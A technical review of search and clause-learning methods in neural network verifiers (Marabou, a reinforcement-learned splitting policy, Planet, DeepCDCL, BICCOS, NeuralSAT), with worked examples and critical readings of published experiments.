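Pseudo-impact scores carry information between branches of the search, but only about which ReLUs seem important. Unlike learned clauses, they cannot rule out any part of the search. Wu and colleagues were still integrating clause learning into Marabou in 2024, and the main preparation they had completed was a new way of storing the search state.

At every split, the verifier must save the current bounds and phases so that it can restore them when it backtracks. Marabou 2.0 keeps them in context-dependent data structures, an idea borrowed from the SMT solver CVC4. Each structure has a level that rises by one at every split. When the search returns to a lower level, the structure automatically restores the values that held there.

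In the shared example, the input of b has bounds [−2, 1] at level 0. If the verifier splits on a and explores the active phase, it moves to level 1 and tightens the bounds to [−1, 1]. When it returns to level 0 to try the inactive phase, the bounds revert to [−2, 1] without any code specific to b. Marabou handles the phase of each ReLU the same way.

An ordinary tree search usually undoes one split at a time, but a solver with clause learning may undo many at once. If every part of the solver had its own way of undoing a split, each would have to handle these jumps correctly. With context-dependent data structures, the solver only has to specify the level to return to, and the structures restore the bounds and phases. Learned clauses must remain available after the jump, so the solver has to store them outside these structures.

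The same mechanism could help with series of similar queries. Wu and colleagues planned to let users add constraints, solve, and then remove the constraints without starting over.

But clause learning requires the solver to identify which phases caused a conflict, as well as to restore the state. The bounds recorded at each level do not identify those phases. Marabou 2.0 could already produce proofs for UNSAT results, though not in every mode. *PICID* later extracted the causes of conflicts from such proofs and used the context-dependent structures to undo decisions.

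## A splitting policy trained by reinforcement learning, 2025–2026

Polarity and pseudo-impact each rank ReLUs by a single formula, and neither is better on every network. Both also start afresh with each query, even though users often run many queries on the same network. Swisa and Katz replaced the fixed formula in Marabou with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) improves its decisions by trial and error. The agent learns from a few queries which splits keep the search tree small, then chooses the splits for the remaining queries.

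### BaBSR

The agent's inputs include scores from BaBSR, a third fixed rule, from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. The verification problem is set up so that a positive lower bound on the network's output proves the property. BaBSR computes a quick lower bound and estimates how much splitting on each unfixed ReLU would raise it. It gets all the scores from a single backward pass through the network, and the verifier splits on the ReLU with the highest score.

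In a network without biases, such as the shared example, the score is

w × (−u·l) / (u − l)

where w measures how strongly the ReLU's output pulls the bound down, and is 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is the largest error that the triangular relaxation allows, which is 1 for a and 2/3 for b.

For the query y ≤ −0.5, the verifier has to show that y = −a + b stays above −0.5. A large a lowers y, so a scores 1. The output of b can only raise y, so b scores 0. BaBSR splits on a, which closes a branch immediately. For the UNSAT query y ≥ 0.25, a scores 0 and b scores 2/3, so BaBSR splits on b, which gives the smaller tree. Polarity picks a for both queries, and pseudo-impact cannot distinguish the two ReLUs on the second. BaBSR does better here because its score depends directly on the property.

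(Swisa and Katz print a slightly different formula, without the factor l, which would choose b for the first query. This is probably a slip in the text.)

### State, action and penalty

At each node of the search tree, the agent receives a description of the subquery, called the state. For every ReLU it contains:

- the lower and upper bounds on the input
- the phase: active, inactive or unfixed
- the ReLU's error in the sum of infeasibilities
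- the polarity
- the BaBSR score

The state also includes the number of unfixed ReLUs, the depth of the node and the number of splits so far. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, the state has about 1,800 values.

An action is a choice of one unfixed ReLU and one phase, so the policy acts as both branching heuristic and direction heuristic.

Swisa and Katz first gave the agent a penalty of 1 for every split, but this did not guide it well enough. They then based the penalty on the size of the subtree below a split. If k ReLUs are unfixed before the split, a full tree over them would contain 2^k − 1 splits. Once the verifier has finished the subtree, the agent receives

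reward = −(splits made in the subtree) / (2^k − 1)

The count includes the split itself. In the shared example, k = 2 at the root, so the denominator is 3. On the query y ≥ 0.25, splitting on b closes both branches at once, so the reward is −1/3. Splitting on a instead leaves one branch that needs a second split, so the reward is −2/3. Only one ReLU is unfixed at that second split, so its denominator is 1 and its reward is −1.

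The agent tries to maximise the total of these rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of 0.9. If it splits on a and explores the active phase first, the total is −2/3 + 0.9 × (−1), or about −1.57. Splitting on b gives −1/3, so an agent that had learned this example perfectly would split on b.

The penalty works less well in large trees. With 10 unfixed ReLUs, a full tree has 1,023 splits, so subtrees of 20 and 200 splits have rewards of about −0.02 and −0.2. With 100 unfixed ReLUs, a full tree has about 10^30 splits, and even a subtree of a million splits has a reward of practically zero. High in the tree, the agent can therefore learn only from rewards further down, and the discount reduces a reward 20 splits later to 12% of its size. The scaling also works against splits that fix many other ReLUs, which are usually good ones, because a subtree of the same size gets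 a larger penalty when fewer ReLUs are unfixed. The penalty for five splits is 5/31 with five unfixed ReLUs but only 5/1,023 with ten.

### Learning from demonstrations

The agent uses a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. After each split, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus 0.9 times the estimated value of the best next action. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates tends to give too high a value, so the agent uses Double DQN, in which one network picks the next action and a second estimates its value.

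Swisa and Katz found that training from scratch took too much computation and did not make verification faster. Few policies work well, and an agent that splits at random rarely finds one. Swisa and Katz therefore recorded the splits that existing heuristics made on training queries and had the agent learn from these demonstrations first. In this phase, the agent updates its estimates from the recorded rewards and learns to rate the heuristic's choice above the alternatives.

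In the second phase, the agent chooses its own splits, at first randomly and then increasingly by its own estimates, until only 5% are random. The weight on imitation falls at the same time, so the agent can depart from the heuristics where it has found better splits.

Training took 5,000 steps with demonstrations and 40,000 without, about two hours in total. A single hard ACAS Xu property can require many more splits than there were training steps.

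### Results on ACAS Xu

Swisa and Katz trained one agent for each of two sets of queries:

- **Safety:** four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 180 queries in all.
- **Robustness:** 1,000 inputs to one of these networks, each with three sizes of allowed change (0.08, 0.09 and 0.1), 3,000 queries in all. The query asks whether such a change can alter the network's advice.

They trained each agent on about 5% of the queries and tested it on the rest, with one processor, 2 GB of memory and an hour per query. The average times count each timeout as one hour.

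| Queries in results | Rule | SAT / UNSAT | Timeouts | Average time (s) | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (170) | Learned policy | 42 / 105 | 23 | 693 | 838,987 |
| | Polarity | 40 / 103 | 27 | 771 | 795,487 |
| | BaBSR | 41 / 104 | 25 | 776 | 779,218 |
| | Pseudo-impact | 23 / 84 | 63 | 1,347 | 1,183,587 |
| Robustness (2,970) | Learned policy | 253 / 2,595 | 122 | 328 | 235,691 |
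| | Polarity | 252 / 2,574 | 144 | 349 | 222,904 |
| | BaBSR | 244 / 2,550 | 176 | 377 | 265,503 |
| | Pseudo-impact | 88 / 2,319 | 563 | 750 | 732,681 |

Among the fixed rules, polarity and BaBSR were nearly tied on the safety queries. BaBSR solved two more, and polarity was about four seconds faster per query. On the robustness queries, polarity solved 32 more than BaBSR and was 7% faster. Pseudo-impact was far behind on both sets, though not on every network Davis and colleagues tested.

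The learned policy solved the most queries and had the lowest average time on both sets. On the robustness queries, Swisa and Katz report reductions in average time from 5.88% against polarity to 56.20% against pseudo-impact. On the safety queries, the reduction was 10% against polarity, 11% against BaBSR and 49% against pseudo-impact. The largest reductions therefore mostly reflect how badly pseudo-impact performs on these networks. The gain over polarity, the best fixed rule, is 6% to 10%.

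Almost all of that gain comes from queries on which polarity timed out. On the 170 safety queries, the learned policy took 13,361 seconds less in total than polarity and had four fewer timeouts, which alone account for 14,400 seconds. Each averaged about the same time on the queries it solved, 238 seconds for the learned policy and 237 for polarity. The robustness queries show the same pattern, with the learned policy having 22 fewer timeouts and a slightly higher average time on solved queries. Swisa and Katz likewise observe that the agent matches the best fixed rule on easy queries and outperforms it on hard ones.

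They also write that the agent reduces the number of iterations compared with modern heuristics. In their tables, it needed fewer iterations than pseudo-impact, and fewer than BaBSR on the robustness queries. But it needed more than polarity, by about 5% on the safety queries and 6% on the robustness queries.

An iteration is one pass through Marabou's main loop, not a split, so more iterations need not mean a larger tree. A run that times out also adds as many iterations as fit into the hour, which makes a rule with faster iterations look worse. On the safety queries, an iteration took 0.83 milliseconds on average with the learned policy and 0.97 with polarity. The tables omit the number of splits, which would have been the natural measure to report because the penalty was designed to reduce it.

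### How far the result reaches

To keep the comparison fair, Swisa and Katz had all four configurations make the first three splits the same way. The experiment therefore does not show whether the agent could make these splits well, even though they affect the size of the tree most. The agent's penalty is also least informative for these splits.

The learned policy solved only slightly more safety queries (147) than BaBSR (145) and polarity (143). Training involves chance, so another agent trained the same way might have solved a few more or fewer. Swisa and Katz report one agent per set and no measure of variation. The lead of 22 queries on the robustness set is better evidence for the learned policy, although those queries all concern one network and use each input three times.

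It is also unclear whether the robustness queries used for training were kept out of testing. Setting aside 5% of the 3,000 queries for training would leave 2,850, but the results cover 2,970. Either the agent trained on fewer queries than stated, or at least 120 of its training queries are also in the results. And unless Swisa and Katz kept all three queries about each input together, the agent may have trained on an input with one size of change and been tested on it with another.

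The safety set is a better test of whether the policy generalizes to new networks. The roughly ten training queries can cover at most about ten of the 45 networks, so most of the test networks were new to the agent. But all 45 have the same architecture and perform closely related tasks. Swisa and Katz leave networks of other sizes to future work, and nobody has tested the policy on image networks, where the number of possible actions would be much larger.

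The experiment also does not show how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning rather than imitation. An agent trained only on the demonstrations would already combine several heuristics, which might account for much of the gain. Testing that agent on the same queries would show how much reinforcement learning adds.

### When training pays for itself

Training costs about 7,200 seconds, so dividing this by the average time saved per query gives the number of queries needed to recover it.

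| Compared with | Safety: saved per query | Safety: queries needed | Robustness: saved per query | Robustness: queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | 79 s | 92 | 21 s | 351 |
| BaBSR | 83 s | 87 | 48 s | 150 |
| Pseudo-impact | 654 s | 11 | 422 s | 17 |

The comparison with polarity matters most, because a user who would otherwise run pseudo-impact on ACAS Xu could switch to polarity without training anything. Compared with polarity, the agent saved 3.7 of about 36 hours on the 170 safety queries and 17 of 288 hours on the 2,970 robustness queries. Subtracting training time reduces these savings to 1.7 and 15 hours.

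These numbers apply only to workloads with a similar share of hard queries, since the trained policy saves almost nothing on easy ones. They also exclude the work of designing the penalty and choosing the training settings, which a user with a different kind of network might have to repeat. Training therefore makes sense for a user who expects to run hundreds of hard queries on the same network or very similar ones. For a few dozen queries, polarity or BaBSR is the better choice.

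### Adaptive rules that need no training

Learned splitting predates this work. Davis and colleagues cite a graph neural network that Lu and Kumar trained in 2019 to choose splits, and note that such policies need training in advance and usually depend on the kind of queries in the training set. Their own lookahead method needs no training, but its trial splits took 11% of the running time on a hard query and 88% on an easy one.

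Lookahead also helped in α,β-CROWN, which is not SMT-based but already has a strong branching rule, filtered smart branching (FSB). FSB takes a shortlist from BaBSR and tries one split on each candidate. Davis and colleagues replaced FSB with two-level lookahead for the first five rounds of splitting. Across six sets of image networks, the number of UNSAT queries solved by splitting rose only from 411 to 413, but the average speedup on each set was between 15% and 24%. They suggest that a learned policy could choose the shortlist for lookahead.

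Trial splits can be used to derive rules about which ReLU phases force others, as well as to rank ReLUs. Davis and Wu (2026) derived such rules in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* and cut timeouts on 163 ACAS Xu queries from 40 to 15. This is a much larger reduction than Swisa and Katz's learned policy achieved, from 27 to 23, but the two results are not directly comparable because the baselines, hardware and time limits were different.

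*PICID* added VSIDS, the scoring rule of satisfiability solvers, to Marabou. VSIDS also adapts during the search without training, but it works only in a verifier that learns conflict clauses.

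## Clause learning by repeated solver calls: Planet and DeepCDCL

The verifiers Planet and DeepCDCL both find short conflict clauses by calling a linear solver again, several times, after a branch has already closed.

### Why the full decision trail makes a poor clause

When a branch closes, the phases on its decision trail cannot all hold together, so negating the whole trail gives a valid clause without another solver call.

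For the query y ≤ −0.5 on the shared example, the verifier might first decide that b is inactive. The relaxation still allows false solutions, such as x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0, a = 0.5 and b = 0, so the verifier splits again and decides that a is inactive. Now y = 0, which contradicts the query. The trail gives the clause "a is active or b is active".

This clause is true but prunes nothing. The verifier next sets a to active with b still inactive, and then sets b to active, and both choices satisfy the clause. The same happens in any plain tree search. Any two branches take opposite phases of one ReLU at the split where they separate, so every other branch already satisfies the trail clause of the branch that closed.

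The contradiction in the example needs only one of the two decisions. An inactive a rules out y ≤ −0.5 by itself, as the earlier split on a showed. The clause "a is active" therefore holds everywhere, including the part of the tree where b is active. (In this small network, bound tightening would fix a there anyway.)

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about branch-and-bound verifiers, but adds that a trail clause can still help in a different tree. If the search in the example restarted and first decided that a is inactive, the trail clause would force b to be active. Such trees are common in solvers that restart.

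That may explain a result from an early version of PICID. *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of clause in Marabou on 2,340 robot navigation queries, 214 of them UNSAT. On the UNSAT queries, even the version with trail clauses was substantially faster than Marabou without clause learning. But every version with clause learning also used restarts and VSIDS, so the experiment does not show how much the clauses contributed.

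### Planet's search

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced both Planet and the triangular relaxation. In Planet, a satisfiability solver chooses the phases, and a linear solver checks them against the relaxation of the whole network.

1. Compute bounds for every neuron and build the relaxation.
2. Apply unit propagation to the phases chosen so far.
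3. Before making another decision, solve the relaxation with those phases imposed.
4. If it has no solution, find a small set of phases that is enough to cause the contradiction. Add the clause that forbids this set, and backtrack.
5. If it has a solution and every phase is fixed, return SAT.
6. Otherwise, let the satisfiability solver choose the next phase and go back to step 2.

Planet runs the check in step 3 before each decision, so it can find a contradiction after a few decisions. A textbook-style implementation in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is simpler. It calls the satisfiability solver PicoSAT to get a complete activation pattern, tests that pattern for a conflict, adds the conflict as a clause and calls the solver again. Without step 4, this version would have to test the patterns one by one.

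### Elastic filtering

For step 4, Planet uses elastic filtering, a technique from linear programming. Chinneck and Dravnieks (1991) developed filters of this kind in *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs* to help modelers find which constraints made a very large model infeasible.

The most direct method is a deletion filter, which drops one constraint at a time and puts it back only if the remaining constraints have a solution. The constraints left at the end form an irreducible infeasible subset, which has no solution but would have one if any single constraint were removed. However, the filter must solve 40 linear programs for a trail of 40 decisions, even if only a few of those decisions matter.

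Elastic filtering starts from the other end, with no phase strictly imposed:

1. Keep the relaxation and the query as they are, but give each phase on the trail a slack variable, which measures how far a solution violates that phase.
2. Minimise the sum of the slacks.
3. If the linear program has a solution, take the phase with the largest slack, impose it strictly from now on, and go back to step 2.
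4. If it has no solution, the phases imposed so far contradict each other. Forbid that combination.

In the example, both phases on the trail are inactive. An inactive ReLU has output zero, so the slacks are the outputs a and b, and the first linear program minimises a + b. This sum corresponds to one of the phase patterns from DeepSoI. The minimum of a + b is 0.5, at a = 0.5 and b = 0, so only the phase of a is violated. The filter imposes a = 0, and the second linear program has no solution. The procedure therefore learns the clause "a is active" after two linear programs.

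Each round except the last imposes one phase, so a clause with k phases takes k + 1 linear programs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* explains that the method imposes the most violated constraints first to reach a conflict sooner.

Chinneck's (2007) tutorial *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* describes the original elastic filter, which differs from Planet's in that it imposes every violated constraint after each round. Each round violates at least one member of every irreducible infeasible subset, so the number of rounds before the final, infeasible one is at most the size of the smallest such subset. Planet's version does not have this guarantee, because the phase with the largest slack may belong to a larger conflict than necessary. In the tutorial's example, where three of seven constraints cause the conflict, the elastic filter finds them with four linear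 programs, while the deletion filter needs seven.

Neither version guarantees an irreducible result, because a phase imposed early may become unnecessary once the filter has imposed others. Chinneck recommends running a deletion filter on the output, which would add k linear programs and bring the total to 2k + 1.

The UNSAT query y ≥ 0.25 shows both the benefit of filtering and the extra work it adds. Suppose the satisfiability solver proposes complete patterns, as in the 2019 implementation. Without filtering, it has to propose all four, and the linear solver refutes each with one linear program. With filtering, the first proposal, in which both ReLUs are inactive, leads to the clause "b is active". The second, with a inactive and b active, leads to "b is inactive". These clauses contradict each other, so the query is UNSAT after two proposals. But each proposal took two linear programs,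 so the total is still four, and filtering saves none with two ReLUs. Each additional ReLU doubles the unfiltered count, while the filtered count depends on how many phases each contradiction requires.

Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries from a collision-avoidance case study, with Yices and Gurobi as baselines, and on a network that recognises MNIST digits. These comparisons do not isolate the value of short clauses, because Yices, an SMT solver, learns clauses too, and Planet also had a relaxation designed for neural networks. Ehlers describes the filtered clauses as much shorter than the trail but gives no lengths, and Planet was still learning long clauses on one query that timed out.

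### DeepCDCL's clauses

In *DEEPCDCL*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that Planet makes too little use of how a split tightens bounds elsewhere, that its satisfiability solver chooses splits without using any information about the network, and that its design does not suit parallel search. Their verifier, DeepCDCL, uses Z3 to handle the clauses, Marabou to analyse the network, and Gurobi to solve the linear programs used to shorten clauses.

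DeepCDCL generates clauses in three ways:

- **From the trail:** when a branch closes, it forbids the whole combination of decisions. (The paper describes this as negating the "disjunction" of the path, but it has to be the conjunction.)
- **From bounds:** when bound tightening after a split fixes the phase of another ReLU, it records this as a clause. In the shared example, making b active forces a to be active, which gives "b is inactive or a is active".
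- **From elastic filtering:** it looks for a smaller set of decisions that already causes the contradiction.

The filter must use the bounds from the root of the search tree. Bounds that the verifier tightened after a decision are valid only under that decision, so the filter cannot use them to test whether the decision was needed. Its relaxation is therefore looser than the one that closed the branch, and sometimes too loose to reproduce the contradiction.

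The query y ≥ 0.6 on the shared example is such a case. If the verifier decides that a is active, the bounds on the input of b shrink from [−2, 1] to [−1, 1]. The upper side of b's triangle becomes b ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, so y is at most 0.5 and the branch closes. With the root bounds, however, the triangle still allows b = 2/3 at x1 = x2 = 0, which gives y = 2/3. The filter therefore finds a solution even when it imposes every decision on the trail, so it produces no clause.

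Liu and colleagues report that ordinary elastic filtering wastes a lot of time on these cases. They therefore introduced a binary search that first imposes all the decisions and stops if the linear program still has a solution. Elastic filtering could detect this just as early, because the minimum of its first linear program is zero exactly when all the decisions can hold together. A more important advantage of binary search may be that it needs fewer linear programs to find a long clause.

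The paper does not give the steps of the search, but one way would be to rank the decisions by their slack and use binary search to find the shortest prefix of the ranking that has no solution. With 40 decisions, this takes about eight linear programs: one for the ranking, one to test all 40 decisions, and about six for the binary search. An elastic filter that ends with 20 phases takes 21. For a clause with three phases, the elastic filter would be faster because it would need only four.

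### Learning in separate threads

Elastic filtering often took significant time, so Liu and colleagues moved it out of the main search. DeepCDCL runs two groups of threads. Solver threads search for a counterexample, and whenever one of them closes a branch, it puts the trail into a shared pool and carries on. Analyser threads take trails from this pool, try to shorten them, and put the resulting clauses into a second pool. At the start of each round, every solver thread collects the new clauses, so a conflict found by one thread can prune the search of all the others.

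The solver threads never wait for a short clause, so a thread may already have explored the branches that the clause would have ruled out by the time it arrives. The analysers therefore process only the most recent trail, which keeps the clauses relevant to the current search. However, when branches close faster than the analysers can work, many trails never get a shorter clause.

### Results against plain Marabou

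Liu and colleagues compared DeepCDCL with Marabou on two sets of queries, using 20 threads. DeepCDCL divided them equally between solving and analysing.

- **ACAS Xu:** 180 queries on the usual 45 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes.
- **MNIST:** 81 robustness queries on each of seven networks, from 10 layers of 10 ReLUs to 6 layers of 256, with a limit of one hour. They removed 97 queries for which a standard attack had already found a counterexample, which left 470.

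| | ACAS Xu | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| SAT queries solved, compared with Marabou | +2 | −6 |
| UNSAT queries solved, compared with Marabou | +47 | +4 |
| Largest speedup on one query | 205 times | 1,478 times |

On ACAS Xu, DeepCDCL was over 100 times as fast as Marabou on 11 queries. On MNIST, it was faster on almost all the UNSAT queries, and at least 25% faster on 75 queries, but it rarely solved one that Marabou could not. It did worse on the SAT queries, solving three that Marabou missed and failing on nine that Marabou solved.

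Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to how the two tools search. Marabou's threads spread over many regions, any of which may contain a counterexample. A DeepCDCL thread that enters a region without a counterexample stays there until it has proved that the region contains none. The division of threads probably matters too, since the ten analysers cannot find a counterexample.

The gain on ACAS Xu is harder to interpret. It was 49 of the 180 queries, so Marabou solved at most 131. In Wu and colleagues' 2020 experiment, Marabou solved 141 on a single core, although it had an hour per query instead of 30 minutes. The comparison may therefore not have used Marabou at its best.

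DeepCDCL differs from Marabou in more than clause learning. It splits the input region a limited number of times before it splits on ReLUs, and input splitting is known to work well on ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs. It also backtracks with simpler data structures. Liu and colleagues did not test a version with these changes but without clause learning, so it is unknown how much of the speedup comes from the learned clauses.

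### One search tree in detail

A case study gives more direct evidence that short clauses can shrink the tree. The query is whether small changes to an image of a 1 can make a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs classify it as a 6. Marabou explored 179 states and closed 90 branches to prove the query UNSAT, while DeepCDCL needed 17 states and five closed branches.

The proof depends on three ReLUs, here called r, s and t. DeepCDCL first learns that r cannot be active. It then learns that s cannot be active when r is inactive, so s must be inactive too. It jumps back almost to the root and sets s to inactive, after which t cannot be active. Finally, it learns that r and t cannot both be inactive, so no case remains.

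These three conflicts involve one, two and two phases, in a network with 512 ReLUs. Elastic filtering would find them with 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 linear programs, and the search had 162 fewer states to explore, so the extra solver calls were clearly worthwhile here. But Liu and colleagues chose this query to illustrate the method, and they give no other clause lengths and no average tree size for the other queries.

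### When shortening a clause is worth the cost

Elastic filtering takes the most time when its result is worth the least:

| Phases in the clause | Linear programs | Activation patterns excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 30 | 31 | 1 in about a billion |

If the verifier solves one linear program per node, a clause with 30 phases must save at least 31 nodes to offset the solver calls used to learn it, yet it applies only where 29 of those phases occur together again. A verifier could limit the loss by stopping the filter after ten rounds, for example, and keeping the trail clause, but it cannot predict which conflicts are short.

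SAT queries make the investment riskier still, because the search may end before any clause has been useful.

Another way to save time is to make each check faster. BICCOS, which Zhou and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN, does this by using bound propagation on a GPU instead of linear programming. While computing the bound that closes a branch, the verifier assigns each split a multiplier. BICCOS keeps every split with a positive multiplier, because that split helped to tighten this bound. It drops any other split that improved the bound by less than the median when the search made it. It then recomputes the bound once, and if the branch still closes, it learns the shorter clause.

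In the experiments, BICCOS made only one such attempt per closed branch, and only during the first 40 rounds of the search. Shortening clauses took about 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard queries. The resulting clauses are probably longer than a full filter would produce, but BICCOS also adds each one to the relaxation as a linear constraint. The clause "a is active or b is active" becomes z_a + z_b ≥ 1, where each z is 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and the relaxation allows values in between. This constraint can tighten bounds before the search has fixed the phase of a or b, which unit propagation cannot do.

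With clauses of this kind, α,β-CROWN proved 125 queries instead of 119 on one set of large image networks, and 140 instead of 135 on another set. The average number of subqueries fell from 63,810 to 18,614 on one smaller CIFAR10 network but rose from 1,566 to 26,609 on another. These averages cover only the queries that each version proved. BICCOS, the version with the clauses, proved more on both networks, so the increase may come from hard queries that the older version never finished.

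## NeuralSAT: clause learning with abstraction-based bounds

Duong and colleagues introduced NeuralSAT in 2023 to handle larger networks than Planet or Marabou could. It keeps the logical search of an SMT solver, including learned clauses, backjumping and restarts. To check the chosen phases, it solves a small linear program and then uses bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer and runs fast on a GPU.

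### The search loop

NeuralSAT repeats the following steps.

1. Apply unit propagation to the learned clauses. If they demand opposite phases of the same ReLU, go to step 6.
2. Solve a linear program that includes only the ReLUs with a chosen phase and leaves out the constraints on all the others. If it has no solution, go to step 6. If it has one and every phase is fixed, return SAT.
3. Use the linear program to tighten the bounds on the network's inputs, then propagate these bounds to the output. If the output bounds rule out a counterexample, go to step 6.
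4. Fix any other ReLU whose new bounds allow only one phase.
5. Choose an unfixed ReLU with filtered smart branching, give it a random phase, and go back to step 1.
6. If no decision is in force, return UNSAT. Otherwise learn a clause from the conflict, undo some decisions, and go back to step 1.

Before the search starts, NeuralSAT also runs two adversarial attacks, which settle many SAT queries quickly.

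The linear program in step 2 is looser than the triangular relaxation because it ignores the unfixed ReLUs. The bounds in step 3 make up for this by enclosing the output of every unfixed ReLU between two linear functions. SMT solvers often avoid a step as thorough as step 4 because checking every variable takes too long. In NeuralSAT the bounds are already available, and the step added only about 4% to the running time on average.

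The UNSAT query y ≥ 0.25 on the shared example shows how the two checks work together. Suppose NeuralSAT first makes b active. The linear program has no constraint linking a to its input, so it cannot refute the query, but it does give x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0. Since x1 is in [0, 1], the input of a cannot be negative, so y = −x1 − x2, which is at most 0. This conflicts with y ≥ 0.25, so NeuralSAT learns that b is inactive. Then y = −a, which is also at most 0. This second conflict depends on no decision, so the query is UNSAT.

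### From a conflict to a learned clause

In longer searches, a conflict can follow from a chain of propagations. NeuralSAT records these propagations in an implication graph with a node for every phase set so far. Arrows run from the phases that forced a propagation to the propagated phase, and each arrow is labelled with the clause responsible. Every phase also has a level, the number of decisions in force when the solver set it.

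Duong and colleagues work through a case with five ReLUs, here called r1 to r5, and four clauses:

- **C1:** r1 is inactive, or r2 is active.
- **C2:** r1 is inactive, or r3 is active, or r5 is active.
- **C3:** r2 is inactive, or r4 is active.
- **C4:** r3 is inactive, or r4 is inactive.

The solver made r5 inactive at level 3 and has now made r1 active at level 6. C1 forces r2 to be active, and C3 then forces r4 to be active. C2 forces r3 to be active, because r1 is active and r5 is inactive. But C4 does not allow r3 and r4 to be active together, so there is a conflict.

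To find the cause, the solver works backwards by resolution. If one clause contains "r3 is active" and another contains "r3 is inactive", at least one of the remaining parts must hold, so the solver can join those parts into a new clause without r3.

1. It starts with the violated clause, C4. The last phase set was that of r3, which C2 forced. Combining C4 and C2 gives "r4 is inactive, or r1 is inactive, or r5 is active".
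2. C3 forced the phase of r4. Combining the result with C3 gives "r2 is inactive, or r1 is inactive, or r5 is active".
3. C1 forced the phase of r2. Combining the result with C1 gives "r1 is inactive, or r5 is active".

The solver stops here because only one phase in the clause, that of r1, comes from level 6. It then jumps back to the second-highest level in the clause, which is level 3, and undoes the decisions at levels 4, 5 and 6. Since r5 is still inactive, the new clause immediately forces r1 to be inactive. (The paper prints the phase of r1 the wrong way round in two places, but its derivation gives this clause.)

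NeuralSAT's conflict analysis explains conflicts between clauses. It is less useful when the conflict comes from the bounds, because bound propagation shows only that the phases on the trail together rule out a counterexample. The published algorithm has no step like elastic filtering to identify which of those phases are needed to rule it out. The analysis can drop a phase that followed from others, but it may have to keep every decision, including irrelevant ones. A clause that keeps every decision, like a plain trail clause, helps only after a restart.

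### What 2^(n − c) measures

Duong and colleagues argue that clause learning becomes more powerful as networks grow. In a network with n ReLUs, a clause over c phases leaves the other n − c ReLUs free, so it can exclude up to 2^(n − c) activation patterns. The largest network in their experiments had 62,464 ReLUs and its learned clauses contained 16 phases on average, so a clause of average length could exclude up to 2^62,448 patterns.

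The number is correct, but it is a poor measure of the time saved. Those 2^62,448 patterns are one in 65,536 of the total, and a 16-phase clause excludes the same share in a network with 100 ReLUs. A verifier without clause learning also excludes 2^62,448 patterns whenever it closes a branch after 16 decisions. If the clause just lists those 16 decisions, it excludes exactly the patterns the search has just finished checking.

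In the shared example, n is 2 and the clause "b is inactive" has one phase, so it excludes 2^(2 − 1) = 2 patterns. Both lie in the branch that NeuralSAT had just closed, so the clause saves no work.

Many of the excluded patterns were already impossible. If bound propagation fixes 60,000 of the 62,464 ReLUs before the first split, 2^2,464 patterns remain, and a clause over 16 of the unfixed ReLUs can exclude at most 2^2,448 of them. Clauses also overlap. A clause with two phases excludes a quarter of all patterns, but two such clauses that share one phase and otherwise involve different ReLUs together exclude three eighths instead of a half.

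Estimating the time saved requires knowing how many nodes the search would have visited without the clause, which Duong and colleagues do not report. They also do not report how long the decision trails were, so the average of 16 does not show whether conflict analysis shortened the clauses.

### The restart experiment

NeuralSAT restarts after a set number of nodes or a set time, then splits on the ReLUs in a different order. In the main test of this feature, it could restart up to three times, after 300 nodes or 50 seconds.

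The test used 60 UNSAT queries on 42 CIFAR10 networks with about 9,000 to 49,000 neurons. Duong and colleagues had removed every query that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB, two leading verifiers, could solve within 20 seconds. With a limit of 30 minutes, restarts raised the number of solved queries from 38 to 58. The median number of decisions fell by 9%, even though each restart repeats part of the search. Restarts made the ten fastest queries slower.

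Duong and colleagues present this as an ablation of clause learning and restarts, but both versions learn clauses, so the experiment measures only what restarts add to clause learning. They argue that restarting without the clauses would be like rerunning the verifier with a different random seed, and would help little. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and a new splitting order can help by itself if the first few splits were poor. A version that restarts and deletes its clauses would have shown how much of the 20-query gain comes from the clauses.

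### The comparison with Marabou

Duong and colleagues also compared NeuralSAT with the Marabou versions from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, neither of which learned clauses. The table gives SAT results before the slash and UNSAT results after it. The first column shows how many queries of each kind had a known answer.

| Queries | NeuralSAT | Marabou, 2021 | Marabou, 2022 | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
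| ACAS Xu (47 / 139) | 47 / 137 | 46 / 138 | 45 / 97 | 46 / 139 |
| MNIST (23 / 56) | 23 / 34 | 20 / 35 | 18 / 29 | 22 / 56 |
| CIFAR10 (43 / 149) | 43 / 144 | none | none | 42 / 148 |
| Residual networks (23 / 49) | 23 / 38 | none | none | 23 / 49 |
| Hard CIFAR10 (0 / 60) | 0 / 58 | none | none | 0 / 60 |

The NeuralSAT paper reports that Marabou did better on the small networks. This holds for the 2021 version under the paper's scoring system, which gives ten points for a proof and one for a counterexample. Counting queries solved, that version tied with NeuralSAT on ACAS Xu, at 184 each, and solved two fewer on MNIST. The 2022 version was well behind on both.

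Marabou solved no queries on the larger image networks. Duong and colleagues suggest that NeuralSAT succeeded there because learned clauses become useful over long searches. But on the standard CIFAR10 set, Marabou stopped with an error on every query, so the result doesn't show how a search without clause learning would have performed. NeuralSAT also computed its bounds on a GPU, while Marabou does not use one.

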